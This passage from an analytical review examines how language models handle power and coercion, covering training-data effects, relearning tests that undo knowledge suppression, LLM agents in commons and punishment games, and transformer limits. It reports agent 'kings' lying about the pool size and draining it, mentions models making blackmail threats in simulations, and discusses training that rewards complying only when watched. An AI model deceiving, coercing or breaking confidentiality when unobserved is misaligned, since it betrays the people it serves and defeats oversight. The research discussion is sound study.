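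The 93% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because all these media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of English pages to about 0.18%. The figure also depends on applying the 2025 classification, which counts Voice of America as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. In Uyghur, state media supply 17.8% of all pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. When a Uyghur speaker asks a model about the authorities, the answer may be heavily influenced by media those authorities control.

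Models can also retrieve such text while answering. When the same researchers let models consult a country's state media on a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Experimenters studying training text should therefore switch off web search.

None of this shows that a model favors its developer's home country. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Misinformation Review, asked four models to rate world leaders. DeepSeek's model, from China, rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, but rated Emmanuel Macron higher still. Mistral's model, from France, did not rate Macron higher than the others did. DeepSeek's model rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese, which the study takes as a sign that the media in each language have some influence.

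Answers may also differ between languages because a developer's restrictions are stricter in one of them. When DeepSeek's model was asked to rate Xi, the reasoning it wrote out before answering included repeated references to avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. Those topics must have been in its training text, so a lack of text doesn't explain why its answer left them out. Chinese restrictions are a less likely explanation for GPT-3.5, an American model, which makes Waight and colleagues' comparison better evidence about the effect of the training text. But only their training experiment held the tuning constant.

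### How fast the content comes back

A relearning test takes less compute than training a large model from the start on different text. The experimenter fine-tunes the existing model on a few examples of the missing content and measures how quickly the model starts producing that content. If the model had learned the content and tuning suppressed it, a few examples should bring it back, even in cases unlike the examples. If the model never learned it, progress should be slow and limited to cases similar to the examples.

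*Deep Ignorance* provides the clearest contrast between filtering training data and suppressing knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out dangerous biology for all but one of them. They then suppressed the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own activations on a chosen subject. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well on ordinary tests of that subject, so someone looking only at the answers could hardly have told which model had read the material.

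The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text filtered out of their training data, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of those methods, failed quickly even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

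That last comparison would be especially useful for the care worker's visa. If an assistant starts to mention her dependence after a few hundred steps on articles about birds and railways, it can't have learned about visas from those articles, so the knowledge must already have been there. A negative result would be less informative, because ordinary tuning may be harder to undo than circuit breaking, which researchers designed for a different purpose.

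Fine-tuning on fifty answers that all point out that a carer's visa depends on her employer could teach the model to write that sentence to every carer. The examples should therefore be minimal pairs. In half of them, the visa should let the carer change employer, and the answer should tell her so. The test cases should include people in other kinds of trouble. The figures in the table are invented. Each model starts out mentioning the dependency in 20% of the cases that contain it and 3% of those that don't (d′ about 1.0). Each cell gives the new share for cases with the dependency, then for cases without it.

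| Model after 50 examples about carers | New carers | Tenants | What it probably learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 5% (d′ 2.5) | 75% / 6% (d′ 2.2) | To use a concept it already had |
| B | 80% / 5% (d′ 2.5) | 22% / 4% (d′ 1.0) | A rule about carers' visas |
| C | 80% / 75% (d′ 0.2) | 70% / 68% (d′ 0.1) | A phrase |

O'Brien and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to make the facts wrong. They expected the false papers to reduce the models' dangerous knowledge, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helped them guess. Guessing can work well on such tests. Before the researchers removed the easiest questions, choosing the longest of four answers was right 46% of the time.

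Even model A's result would need a further check. Facts about a particular virus are hard to infer from other knowledge, so a model that never read them has to learn them one by one. Dependence on a sponsor is easier to infer. A model that has read about visas and about countries in debt might need only a few examples to combine them for the first time, and the result would look like suppressed knowledge coming back. The experimenter can measure this effect by inventing a kind of dependence that appears in no training text, such as a valley where lodgers may draw water only with a token from the miller. If the model learns to explain the lodgers' position as quickly as the carer's, the speed of relearning is no evidence that it already knew about the carer's.

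## Putting models in groups with unequal power and penalties

Explaining a power relation and acting on it are separate abilities, so a model that can explain why the lodgers depend on the miller might still ignore that dependence when it plays one of them. A model might correctly tell the care worker that her employer could end her sponsorship, and then, playing a carer in a simulated household, refuse the extra hours as if refusing carried no risk. Playing the employer, it might claim as many evenings as it can without ever mentioning the visa. In a game, researchers decide who controls what and record what each agent does, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes about power. The results need careful interpretation, because the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt and the model loses nothing itself.

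### A shared pool with a boss or a king

In a common-pool resource game, several players draw on one stock, which renews itself if they leave enough of it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted such a game from a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone. Each agent's payoff for the round is

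payoff = (what it takes) / 3 + (what everyone leaves) / 4

If all four take $15, then $60 remains, each earns $5 + $15 = $20, and the pool refills. If one takes $30 while the others take $15, it earns $21.25, the others earn $16.25, and the next round starts with only $90. If all four take $30, each earns $10 and the game ends. Taking more always earns a player slightly more now, but it costs the others much more than that player gains.

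Borah then gave the fourth agent more power in three steps. The counts in the table combine eleven models with five runs each.

| Game | What the fourth agent can do | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Chooses at the same time as the others and takes at most $30 | 52 of 55 |
| Boss | Sees what the others took, then takes at most $30 | 36 of 55 |
| King | Sees what the others took, then takes as much of the rest as it likes | 15 of 55 |
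| King with announcement | As king, but first tells the others how big the pool is, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 |

In the equal game, every model except o4-mini kept the pool going in every run. Under a king, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept it going in every run, DeepSeek V3.2 in three runs of five and o3 in two. The other seven models never did. The five runs of each model are far from independent, because Borah set the models to pick their most likely token every time, and several produced identical results in all five. The effective sample is therefore closer to 11 models than to 55 runs. Still, no model kept the pool going more often under a king than among equals.

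### Whether the agents registered the power

The collapse happens partly because a king can empty the pool and a boss can't. An agent that always takes nearly all it can will therefore do more damage as king, even if it doesn't represent itself as having power. In Borah's examples, GPT-4o-mini took the full $30 as boss and $72 of the remaining $78 as king.

The behaviour of the other three agents is more informative, because their own options are the same in both games. With o3, one of them first took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain in round 6.4 on average under a boss, but in round 1.2 under a king. With GPT-5, this happened in round 12 under a boss and round 1.8 under a king. One o3 worker expected the boss to take $30, so it took only $9 to keep the total below $60. In a game with a king, the o3 peasants reasoned that he would take whatever they left, and each took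 $30 while it could. Neither the boss nor the king had acted yet, so the agents were responding to what the boss or king could do, which is power in Emerson's sense.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong limit explanation, but a weaker version is still possible because the prompt for every peasant stated that the king "may take everything remaining if he chooses". The care worker's story has no such sentence, so a model has to infer the power imbalance from the visa, the house and the wages.

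According to the data explanation, models should do better in roles that are familiar from their training text, and kings who take everything from their peasants are very familiar. Borah tested this by renaming the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o's leader took 30.0% of what was left in an average round, against 29.7% when it was called a king, and GPT-4o-mini's took 98.3%, against 96.1%. These two models, at least, were responding to the rules rather than acting out a story. The result might be different for a household whose rules are unstated.

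The models' quiz answers were a poor guide to how they acted. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions about how much an agent can take without shrinking the pool, yet its king destroyed the pool in the first round of every run. Llama 3.3 70B also did well on these questions, but in one game its peasants took $15 each, its king took $60, and the pool fell to $30. The peasants then took what they called a balanced $9 each, which left $3. They had applied a rule that suited a full pool without recalculating it for a small one.

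Borah says GPT-4o-mini failed because it planned only one round ahead. The prompts may have encouraged this, since they give a formula for "your payoff this month" but no instruction to maximise the total over twelve months. As printed, they also leave out the $12 threshold, which implies that $6 left in the pool would become $12 the next month. Even so, the king chose badly by leaving $6. Taking $18 and leaving $60 would have earned $21 in that round and refilled the pool, while taking $72 earned $25.50 and left almost nothing.

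The prompts also help to explain the lying. In the six models Borah analysed, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The figure was usually too low, which gives the peasants a reason to take less. But the prompt had told the king that its figure "does not need to match the true pool value". The models used control over information when they were given it, which doesn't show that they would seek it.

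GPT-4o's restraint as king was at least partly calculated, though it might look like the agreeableness that the tuning explanation predicts. In the last round, its king went from taking about $15 to about $75 and explained that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. Borah tested no base models, so the game can't show what tuning contributed.

The game leaves out almost everything that Emerson thought could change a power relation. Borah acknowledges that the agents can't talk, punish anyone or form a coalition. They also have no other pool to go to, and the king doesn't need them for anything, whereas the care worker's employer needs someone his mother trusts. Adding a second, smaller pool would be an easy start. If the peasants' behaviour didn't change when they had somewhere else to go, the model would be reacting to the word "everything" in the prompt and not to their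 dependence.

### Groups that look human

Cox and colleagues' human groups played the game with a king only once, so Borah compared them with the models' first rounds. The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, o3's $12.60, GPT-5's $25.80, Llama's $60.00 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. Borah concludes that GPT-4o is closest to people, but the people knew that there would be no second round, while GPT-4o had a reason to hold back because eleven more rounds followed. GPT-4o's last round is a better match in that respect. Its kings took about four times as much as the human kings in that round, although only after eleven rounds in which everybody had held back.

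The paper also reports that the human peasants left $13.41 in the pool, which can't be right if the kings then took $18.16. The figures fit the other results if $13.41 is how much of the $30 limit each peasant didn't take. In that case, the peasants left about $70 in total, and the human kings took roughly a quarter of it.

An average of that size could come from every king taking a quarter, or from a quarter of the kings taking everything and the rest taking nothing. A model could match the average and still be wrong about every king. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found this kind of mismatch in a game between equals. They gave nine open models the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment, on networks of just over 600 players. In each round, a player either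 cooperates or defects with all its neighbours. Two cooperators get 7 points each, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, and players get nothing in every other case. The prompts called the choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a textbook game.

Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But on a regular grid, where everyone had four neighbours, its agents differed from one another much less than the human players did. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. Llama 4's agents cooperated in 29% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

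The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently than humans did. On the same grid, after a Llama agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by 39 points on average. After it defected, it became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, the 39-point difference fell to 25 points, so random noise accounts for only part of it.

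The group-level match is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose Llama 4 from the nine models for having the closest group result. The other models cooperated at very different rates. Versions of two older Llama models that other developers had modified to change their alignment also behaved differently from the originals, which suggests that tuning affects how a whole group behaves. Again, though, nobody ran the base models.

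For the three explanations, a total that looks human is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people respond to one another. Relying on such a total in practice would also be risky. Suppose a ministry simulated a thousand live-in carers to predict how many would leave if the visa rules were relaxed. The simulation could match today's number of departures exactly and still mispredict departures under the new rules, because those depend on how each carer reacts to the change.

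### Paying to punish

Nobody can punish the king in Borah's study, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which agents can pay to punish each other. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a common fund, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among all seven. If every agent contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, that agent ends up with 47.4 tokens and the other six with 27.4 each.

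Each round, the agents can choose between a group without sanctions and a group with them. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. If each of the six contributors spends a token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and is left with 29.4, less than it would have had by contributing. But each punisher spends its own token on a benefit that all of them share, so each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. Axelrod's answer to this problem was a metanorm, under which people also punish those who fail to punish.

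The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with the same design. The human share for the group with sanctions is from its final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
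| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, contributed less than the others. That is true of the models they tested, all of which are now old, but it doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and may differ from the rest in other ways, and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort went up.

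The last column is more relevant to the omission of power. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Yet in Rai and colleagues' study, models predicted more punishment from others than people predicted. We would expect roughly this pattern if the tuning explanation is right, because an assistant trained to be kind would know about punishment but be reluctant to use it.

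But the explanation could also lie in the game itself. In the groups run by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama, every agent always gave more than a quarter of its tokens, so there was no serious free-rider to punish. Each punishment also destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three taken, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The agents in the high-effort o3-mini groups earned 37 tokens a round on average, counting the 20 they received for sanctions. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. To test for reluctance, an experimenter could add a simple program that never contributes to each group and see whether the models punish it. Running the base version of Llama in the same game would then show whether any reluctance came from tuning.

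### Learning what a group enforces

In that game the prompt described the sanctions, but nobody told the care worker the rules when she arrived in town. She had to work out from the other carers, and from the way the neighbours looked at her, that carers aren't supposed to count evening hours. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn an enforced rule this way.

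The small model Gemma 3 4B, as a newcomer, discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's latest message follows a rule that nobody has told it, such as writing "plok" in place of "therefore". If the message breaks the rule, they answer "No response." The newcomer depends on them because it gets more questions right when they share their reasoning.

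Invented rules separate learning from recall. A model that thanks its host may have learned from what happens to guests who don't, or it may be repeating etiquette guides from its training data. A model that starts using "plok" must have picked it up from the group, because the word is made up. Some of the study's rules don't show learning this clearly. Agents followed one of them in 66% of rounds, more than any other, but it only required at least three paragraphs, which a model that tends to give long answers may write anyway.

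The newcomer rarely followed the rule when given only a record of its last ten discussions, even with Claude Sonnet in that role. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, although learning the rule would have raised it. The researchers then added "normative modules", in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. With the simplest module, which imitates the style of past conversations, the newcomer followed the rule about 61% of the time, the best result. Other modules first try to state the rule, compare accepted messages with refused ones, or track what each agent seems to believe.

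Results depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the modules, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano each averaged about 35%. Small differences in the rule also mattered. With the imitation module, Qwen learned to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" 2% of the time.

The prompts differed in a way that weakens the comparison between the plain newcomer and the modules. The plain newcomer's prompt doesn't mention that the group might have a rule, and only tells it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. The prompts for at least two of the modules tell the model that there is a hidden rule to find, and the imitation module's prompt tells it to copy the others' patterns. A fairer baseline would add one sentence to the newcomer's prompt saying that the group has an unstated rule. If the newcomer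 then succeeded, it was able to learn the rule all along but hadn't looked for one. Tuning might explain why it hadn't looked, since tuning rewards assistants for carrying out stated instructions.

The results fit the other explanations less well. A lack of training text about "plok" can't explain why one model learns it and another doesn't, although the models' training text may differ in how often it describes newcomers learning how a group works. If a fixed limit of the architecture prevented this kind of learning, Gemma 4 31B shouldn't do twice as well as the other two models, unless they were too small.

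In a second experiment, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best generally copied the most habits. In one case the rule was only to include a lightning bolt, but the model concluded that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish".

Copying everything makes some sense when it has no downside, because the newcomer always gets an answer, though it never learns which part mattered. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers still didn't become selective, and with Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues cite comparable studies in which young children copy a pointless action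 less when doing so has a downside for them.

This problem is more serious for the care worker, who can see that the other carers stay late but needs to know whether anyone would punish her for leaving at six. A model that can't distinguish a habit from an enforced rule might describe in detail what carers usually do but be unable to predict reliably what would happen to one who stopped doing it.

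### Adding a threat

None of these games contains coercion as defined here. Borah's king can take everything but can't tell the peasants beforehand what would make it do so. In the blackmail simulations that Sornette and colleagues cite, the models made the threats, so the results don't show whether a model that receives a threat considers how much power the threatener has.

The commons game could test this with one extra message. Suppose all four agents have taken $15 each for several rounds, for a baseline payoff of $20 each. The leader then sends a message threatening to take all it can if any of the others takes more than $9. If the three obey and the leader takes $15, each of the three earns $22.50. If they refuse and keep taking $15, a king that carries out the threat leaves each of them with $5. A boss can take no more than $30, so carrying out the same threat leaves each of them with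 $16.25. The threat is worded the same in both games, but refusing costs each of them $17.50 under the king and $6.25 under the boss. A model that reacts only to threatening language will obey both equally, while one that takes account of power will obey the king more often.

The experimenter could then ask each agent that obeyed why it took only $9. If a model obeys the king much more often than the boss, but answers that it wanted to be fair to everyone, it has responded to the king's power and left it out of its explanation.

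## Testing for a limit in the architecture

In the commons game, the prompt stated the leader's power outright. In other cases, a model has to work out who has power over whom, and some households involve many more facts than the care worker's. A limit in the architecture would be most likely to show up in such cases.

### What would count as a limit

An answer that leaves out the visa is evidence of a limit in the architecture only if the other explanations can be ruled out. The base model would have to make the same mistake as the tuned one, even when the question is about the visa. Training on thousands of worked examples shouldn't fix the problem. A larger model of the same design might handle harder cases, but it should still fail when the cases get hard enough. The errors should also grow with something measurable, such as the number of people who depend on one another. Newcomers' failure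 to learn a group's invented rules doesn't meet this standard, because added modules often helped. A bias towards high rank doesn't meet it either, because the bias shrinks in larger models.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer passes the text through its layers once to produce each token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from earlier ones. A longer story gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers, so the model can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token.

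Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass stays within TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The basic method is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join these circuits together, so that a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

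Finding out whether two points in a network are connected probably lies outside TC⁰. In the care worker's town, this could mean finding out whether a businessman she has never met can put pressure on her through a series of people who each depend on the one before. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that the claim about TC⁰ rests on a common conjecture. Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) call problems like connectivity "provably unsolvable" for a transformer that answers immediately, but they add in a footnote that this depends on a conjecture of this kind.

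A theorem in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) needs no conjecture. It concerns two lookups in a row, such as finding a worker's employer and then finding who controls that employer's permit. A single layer can't get this right in every case for n people if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

Here H is the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel, d is how many numbers the layer holds for each token, and p is the number of bits in each number. With 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, roughly as in Llama 3.1 8B, the left side is about 2.1 million. The right side, with logarithms to base 2, exceeds that only when the lookup covers more than about 124,000 people, so the theorem doesn't apply to a single layer of this size for smaller lookups. The model also has 32 layers, not one.

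### One dependency and many

To infer that the care worker depends on her employer for housing, a model has to identify who owns the house and match him to the man asking her to stay late. None of these results shows that a model can't do this.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers trained from scratch and of five large language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. One task was to say whether a network contains a particular direct link, which resembles asking whether B depends on A. Another was to say whether any path leads from one point to another. At the largest size tested, the large models could handle direct links, but none solved the path task.

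Transformers are rather well suited to following chains because they don't need a layer for every link. Suppose A controls B's permit, B controls C's wage, and so on. One layer can identify who controls each person. The next can combine those results to identify who is two links up, and further layers can reach four links and then eight. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes a transformer that follows k links with 1 + log₂ k layers, so 16 links take only 5 layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in order, need either k layers or a very large width. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds that the distance a transformer can search ahead grows exponentially with its depth.

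The exact number of layers a plain chain needs is still unknown. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a lower bound for a harder task, in which every lookup also needs a separate piece of information from the question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that no such bound seems to exist for plain chains.

Even if an architecture can express a solution, training may not find it. Altabaa and colleagues' small four-layer transformers learned to follow one link, but followed two only in the shortest inputs and never followed three, although transformers can express solutions to all of these. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that training can succeed, but only with a lot of data. The small transformers also failed at first to learn the direct-link task, but learned it when training gave them feedback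 on every link, not just the final answer. An experimenter who saw only the first attempt could have mistaken the failure for a limit of the architecture.

As the inputs grew longer, the large models failed to identify which of two symbols was more common. The architecture can't be the reason, since small transformers with only four layers learned the task easily. Even surveys can confuse a limit of the architecture with a failure to learn. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that transformers of constant depth cannot compute in one pass. But binary addition lies within TC⁰, and Altabaa and colleagues attribute transformers' trouble with it to learning.

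Some social problems could still be hard to solve in a single pass. Suppose that each month, two of five licensed sponsors swap their workers. To say who ends up sponsoring the care worker, a model has to track her through every swap. If the history is long enough, no transformer of fixed depth can do this kind of tracking in one pass, unless another standard conjecture is false. Beliefs about beliefs may be hard for similar reasons. Whether the neighbour speaks up about the unpaid hours depends on what he thinks the others think of meddling, and each of them may be wondering the same about him. This comparison is only a conjecture, because the formal results are about networks and sequences, not beliefs.

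### What written steps add

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for different rates at which the number of written steps grows with the input's length, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
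| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including tracking the sponsors' exchanges |
| About n² | Whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Their proofs of what written steps make possible assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Written steps also seem to help in practice, though. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' task settings at every length they tested.

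Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models use written reasoning of this kind, so the limits of a single pass matter less for current assistants. Even an ordinary 300-word answer takes several hundred passes. These passes help only if the model writes down the relevant links. If it begins with the care worker's fear of disappointing people and continues in the same way, it may never mention her visa.

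More reasoning may not help with simple omissions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning improved three models' results on mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper explains this by classing the exams as TC⁰ problems. That label is loose, because such classes describe how difficulty grows with input length, and an exam is a fixed list of questions. But the care worker's case, like many exam questions, depends more on recognising what matters than on a long calculation. If a model reasons for a page and still leaves out the visa, too few sequential steps is an unlikely cause.

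### A chain of permits and wages

The limit explanation can be tested with chains of different lengths. In a story, A controls B's permit, B controls C's wage, C owns D's room, and so on down to the care worker. A second chain of the same length starts with K and ends with somebody else. The sentences come in random order, and the question is whether A or K can make the care worker stay late. A model that guesses will be right half the time.

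The story also needs a rule that everyone does what the person controlling their permit, wage or room asks. Otherwise the answer is unclear, because A can have power over B, and B over C, without A having power over C. In Dahl's terms, the scope of A's power over B may not include how B treats C.

The non-social version replaces the people with water tanks. Tank A fills tank B, tank B fills tank C, and the question is whether the water in the last tank comes from A or K. The names, sentence order and approximate sentence length stay the same. Stories with short chains include irrelevant sentences so that text length alone doesn't make the long chains harder. In the one-pass condition, the experimenter switches off reasoning and requires a single-letter answer. In the other condition, the model writes out each link before answering.

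The figures below are invented. Models X and Y perform equally well on the tanks but differ on the people.

| Version | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, one pass | 98% | 95% | 80% | 58% | 51% |
| Tanks, written steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| People, one pass, model X | 97% | 94% | 79% | 58% | 50% |
| People, written steps, model X | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
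| People, one pass, model Y | 80% | 67% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| People, written steps, model Y | 80% | 68% | 56% | 51% | 50% |

Falling accuracy isn't enough to show a limit, because small errors add up along a chain. If a model follows each link correctly with probability q, and guesses whenever it has lost track, its accuracy over k links is

accuracy = qᵏ + (1 − qᵏ)/2

An accuracy of 98% on one link gives q = 0.96, which predicts 76% on 16 links. The models' accuracy on 16 tanks is 51% when they answer in one pass, so something other than accumulated slips is going wrong. Writing out the steps nearly removes the problem, which suggests that the models run out of sequential steps. Model X has the same difficulty with people as with tanks, so its weakness in reasoning is general. That weakness could explain omissions in complicated households, but not in the care worker's household, where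 everything depends directly on one man.

Model Y scores only 80% on a single link between people, which gives q = 0.6. The formula then predicts 68%, 56%, 51% and 50% for the longer chains, and the model's scores with written steps match these. Writing out the steps doesn't help because the model misreads the same links one at a time. It doesn't have this trouble with tanks, so the cause is probably its training text or its tuning. Testing the base version of model Y, and then adding training text about permits and wages, would help show which.

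The experimenter should count refusals to answer separately, since they don't show that the model lost track of the chain.

### Whether a model needs something to lose

A philosophical version of the limit explanation doesn't depend on the number of layers. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that language models are "predictors, not parties". A model learns to predict text about conflicts without bearing the consequences of those conflicts. On their account, cooperation, defection and the punishment of defectors exist only among parties who could gain by acting against the group. A larger model would predict such behaviour more accurately but would still have no interests of its own.

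How widely this argument applies depends on whether a model has to represent coercion, simulate people under coercion, or be coerced itself. Representing coercion means keeping track of who can threaten whom and with what. The ministry's thousand imaginary carers are an example of simulating people under coercion. A model can be coerced itself only if it has something to lose.

Explaining the care worker's situation requires only representation, and Downes and colleagues concede of cooperation that "a disinterested observer can model it with arbitrary accuracy". For example, a solicitor who has never needed a visa can explain what losing one would mean. They also object that a text usually records what people did and not what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise, so it leaves the incentives partly unknown. This could affect representation, since a text about the care worker may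 not show what would have happened if she had refused. But accounts by carers who did refuse could help to fill this gap in the training text, so the objection supports the data explanation.

Simulation is harder, because a simulated population has to vary as people do. Some carers would refuse, some would comply and resent it, and some would inform on the others. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much the simulated people varied. Most of those that did check found less variation than among real people. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but chose the rest much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues treat this "average persona" as an inherent limitation of current models. However, preference training could also cause it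 by concentrating a model's answers on the most likely ones, and testing base models, which haven't had that training, would help to tell.

Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents from three tuned models, in groups of four that drew on a shared stock of materials for eight periods. In one condition, the amount an agent took had no lasting effect on that agent. In another, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out, so it had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to stay in. The reserve changed how much the Llama and Nova agents later said they would take, but not the Claude agents. None of the agents that answered the follow-up questions planned always to take the maximum. In an earlier experiment with a different game, about 30% of people were free riders.

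The researchers admit that the game couldn't have produced free riders, because it was programmed to give every agent whatever it asked for, so no agent's share affected another's. They find it more telling that 22% to 32% of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, as though they were following a script about sharing and ignoring their own survival. But the bankrupt Claude agents took 13.4 on average, only 0.35 less than they needed, which looks at least as much like poor arithmetic as indifference to survival.

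They also cite a study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos in which the base version of Llama 3 8B tended to cooperate more than the tuned version. If that holds for other models and games, tuning isn't what makes simulated groups too agreeable. It wouldn't show that a lack of stakes is the cause, since the training text may simply contain a lot of cooperation. They next propose a more informative experiment that compares ordinary models, models with lasting consequences within a game, and models trained on the consequences of their own choices. If only the last group produced free riders and punishers in roughly human proportions, the argument from stakes would be much stronger for simulation.

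Having nothing at stake matters most to whether a model can itself be coerced. A model can lose points in a game and change its behaviour, but that doesn't settle whether it can be worse off in the way a frightened carer can. Its advice about her visa doesn't depend on whether it can be worse off in that way.

### Whether training can instil a norm

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that reward-based training cannot give a model norms in the full sense. They compare it to a speed camera. A fine puts a price on speeding, and a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay. A norm against fraud is different, because it excludes the fraudster's gain as a reason for acting. The argument has these main steps:

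1. Reward-based training affects a model only through the rewards it gives to behaviour.
2. A reward can express a norm only as a cost for breaking it, so a large enough gain can outweigh the norm.
3. Training imposes that cost only when it detects a violation.
4. It therefore can't favour a model that always complies over one that complies only when it would get caught.
5. If an undetected violation is the only way to complete a task, training rewards the model that commits it.

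They illustrate this with an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must keep its employer's messages confidential. If nobody is checking and leaking a message would close the deal, training favours leaking it. For norms that no gain should override, they recommend making violations impossible, for instance with a separate program that blocks messages to unauthorised recipients.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what the reward can express to what the model learns. Parents also punish only the lies they notice, yet some children grow up to be honest when nobody is watching. Baum and colleagues allow that something like a real constraint might emerge in a model, and say their claim is about what training selects for, not what the network contains. They add that supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalise violations, so their point about penalties doesn't apply to it. Their more defensible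 conclusion is that good behaviour in tests can't show whether a model would comply unobserved.

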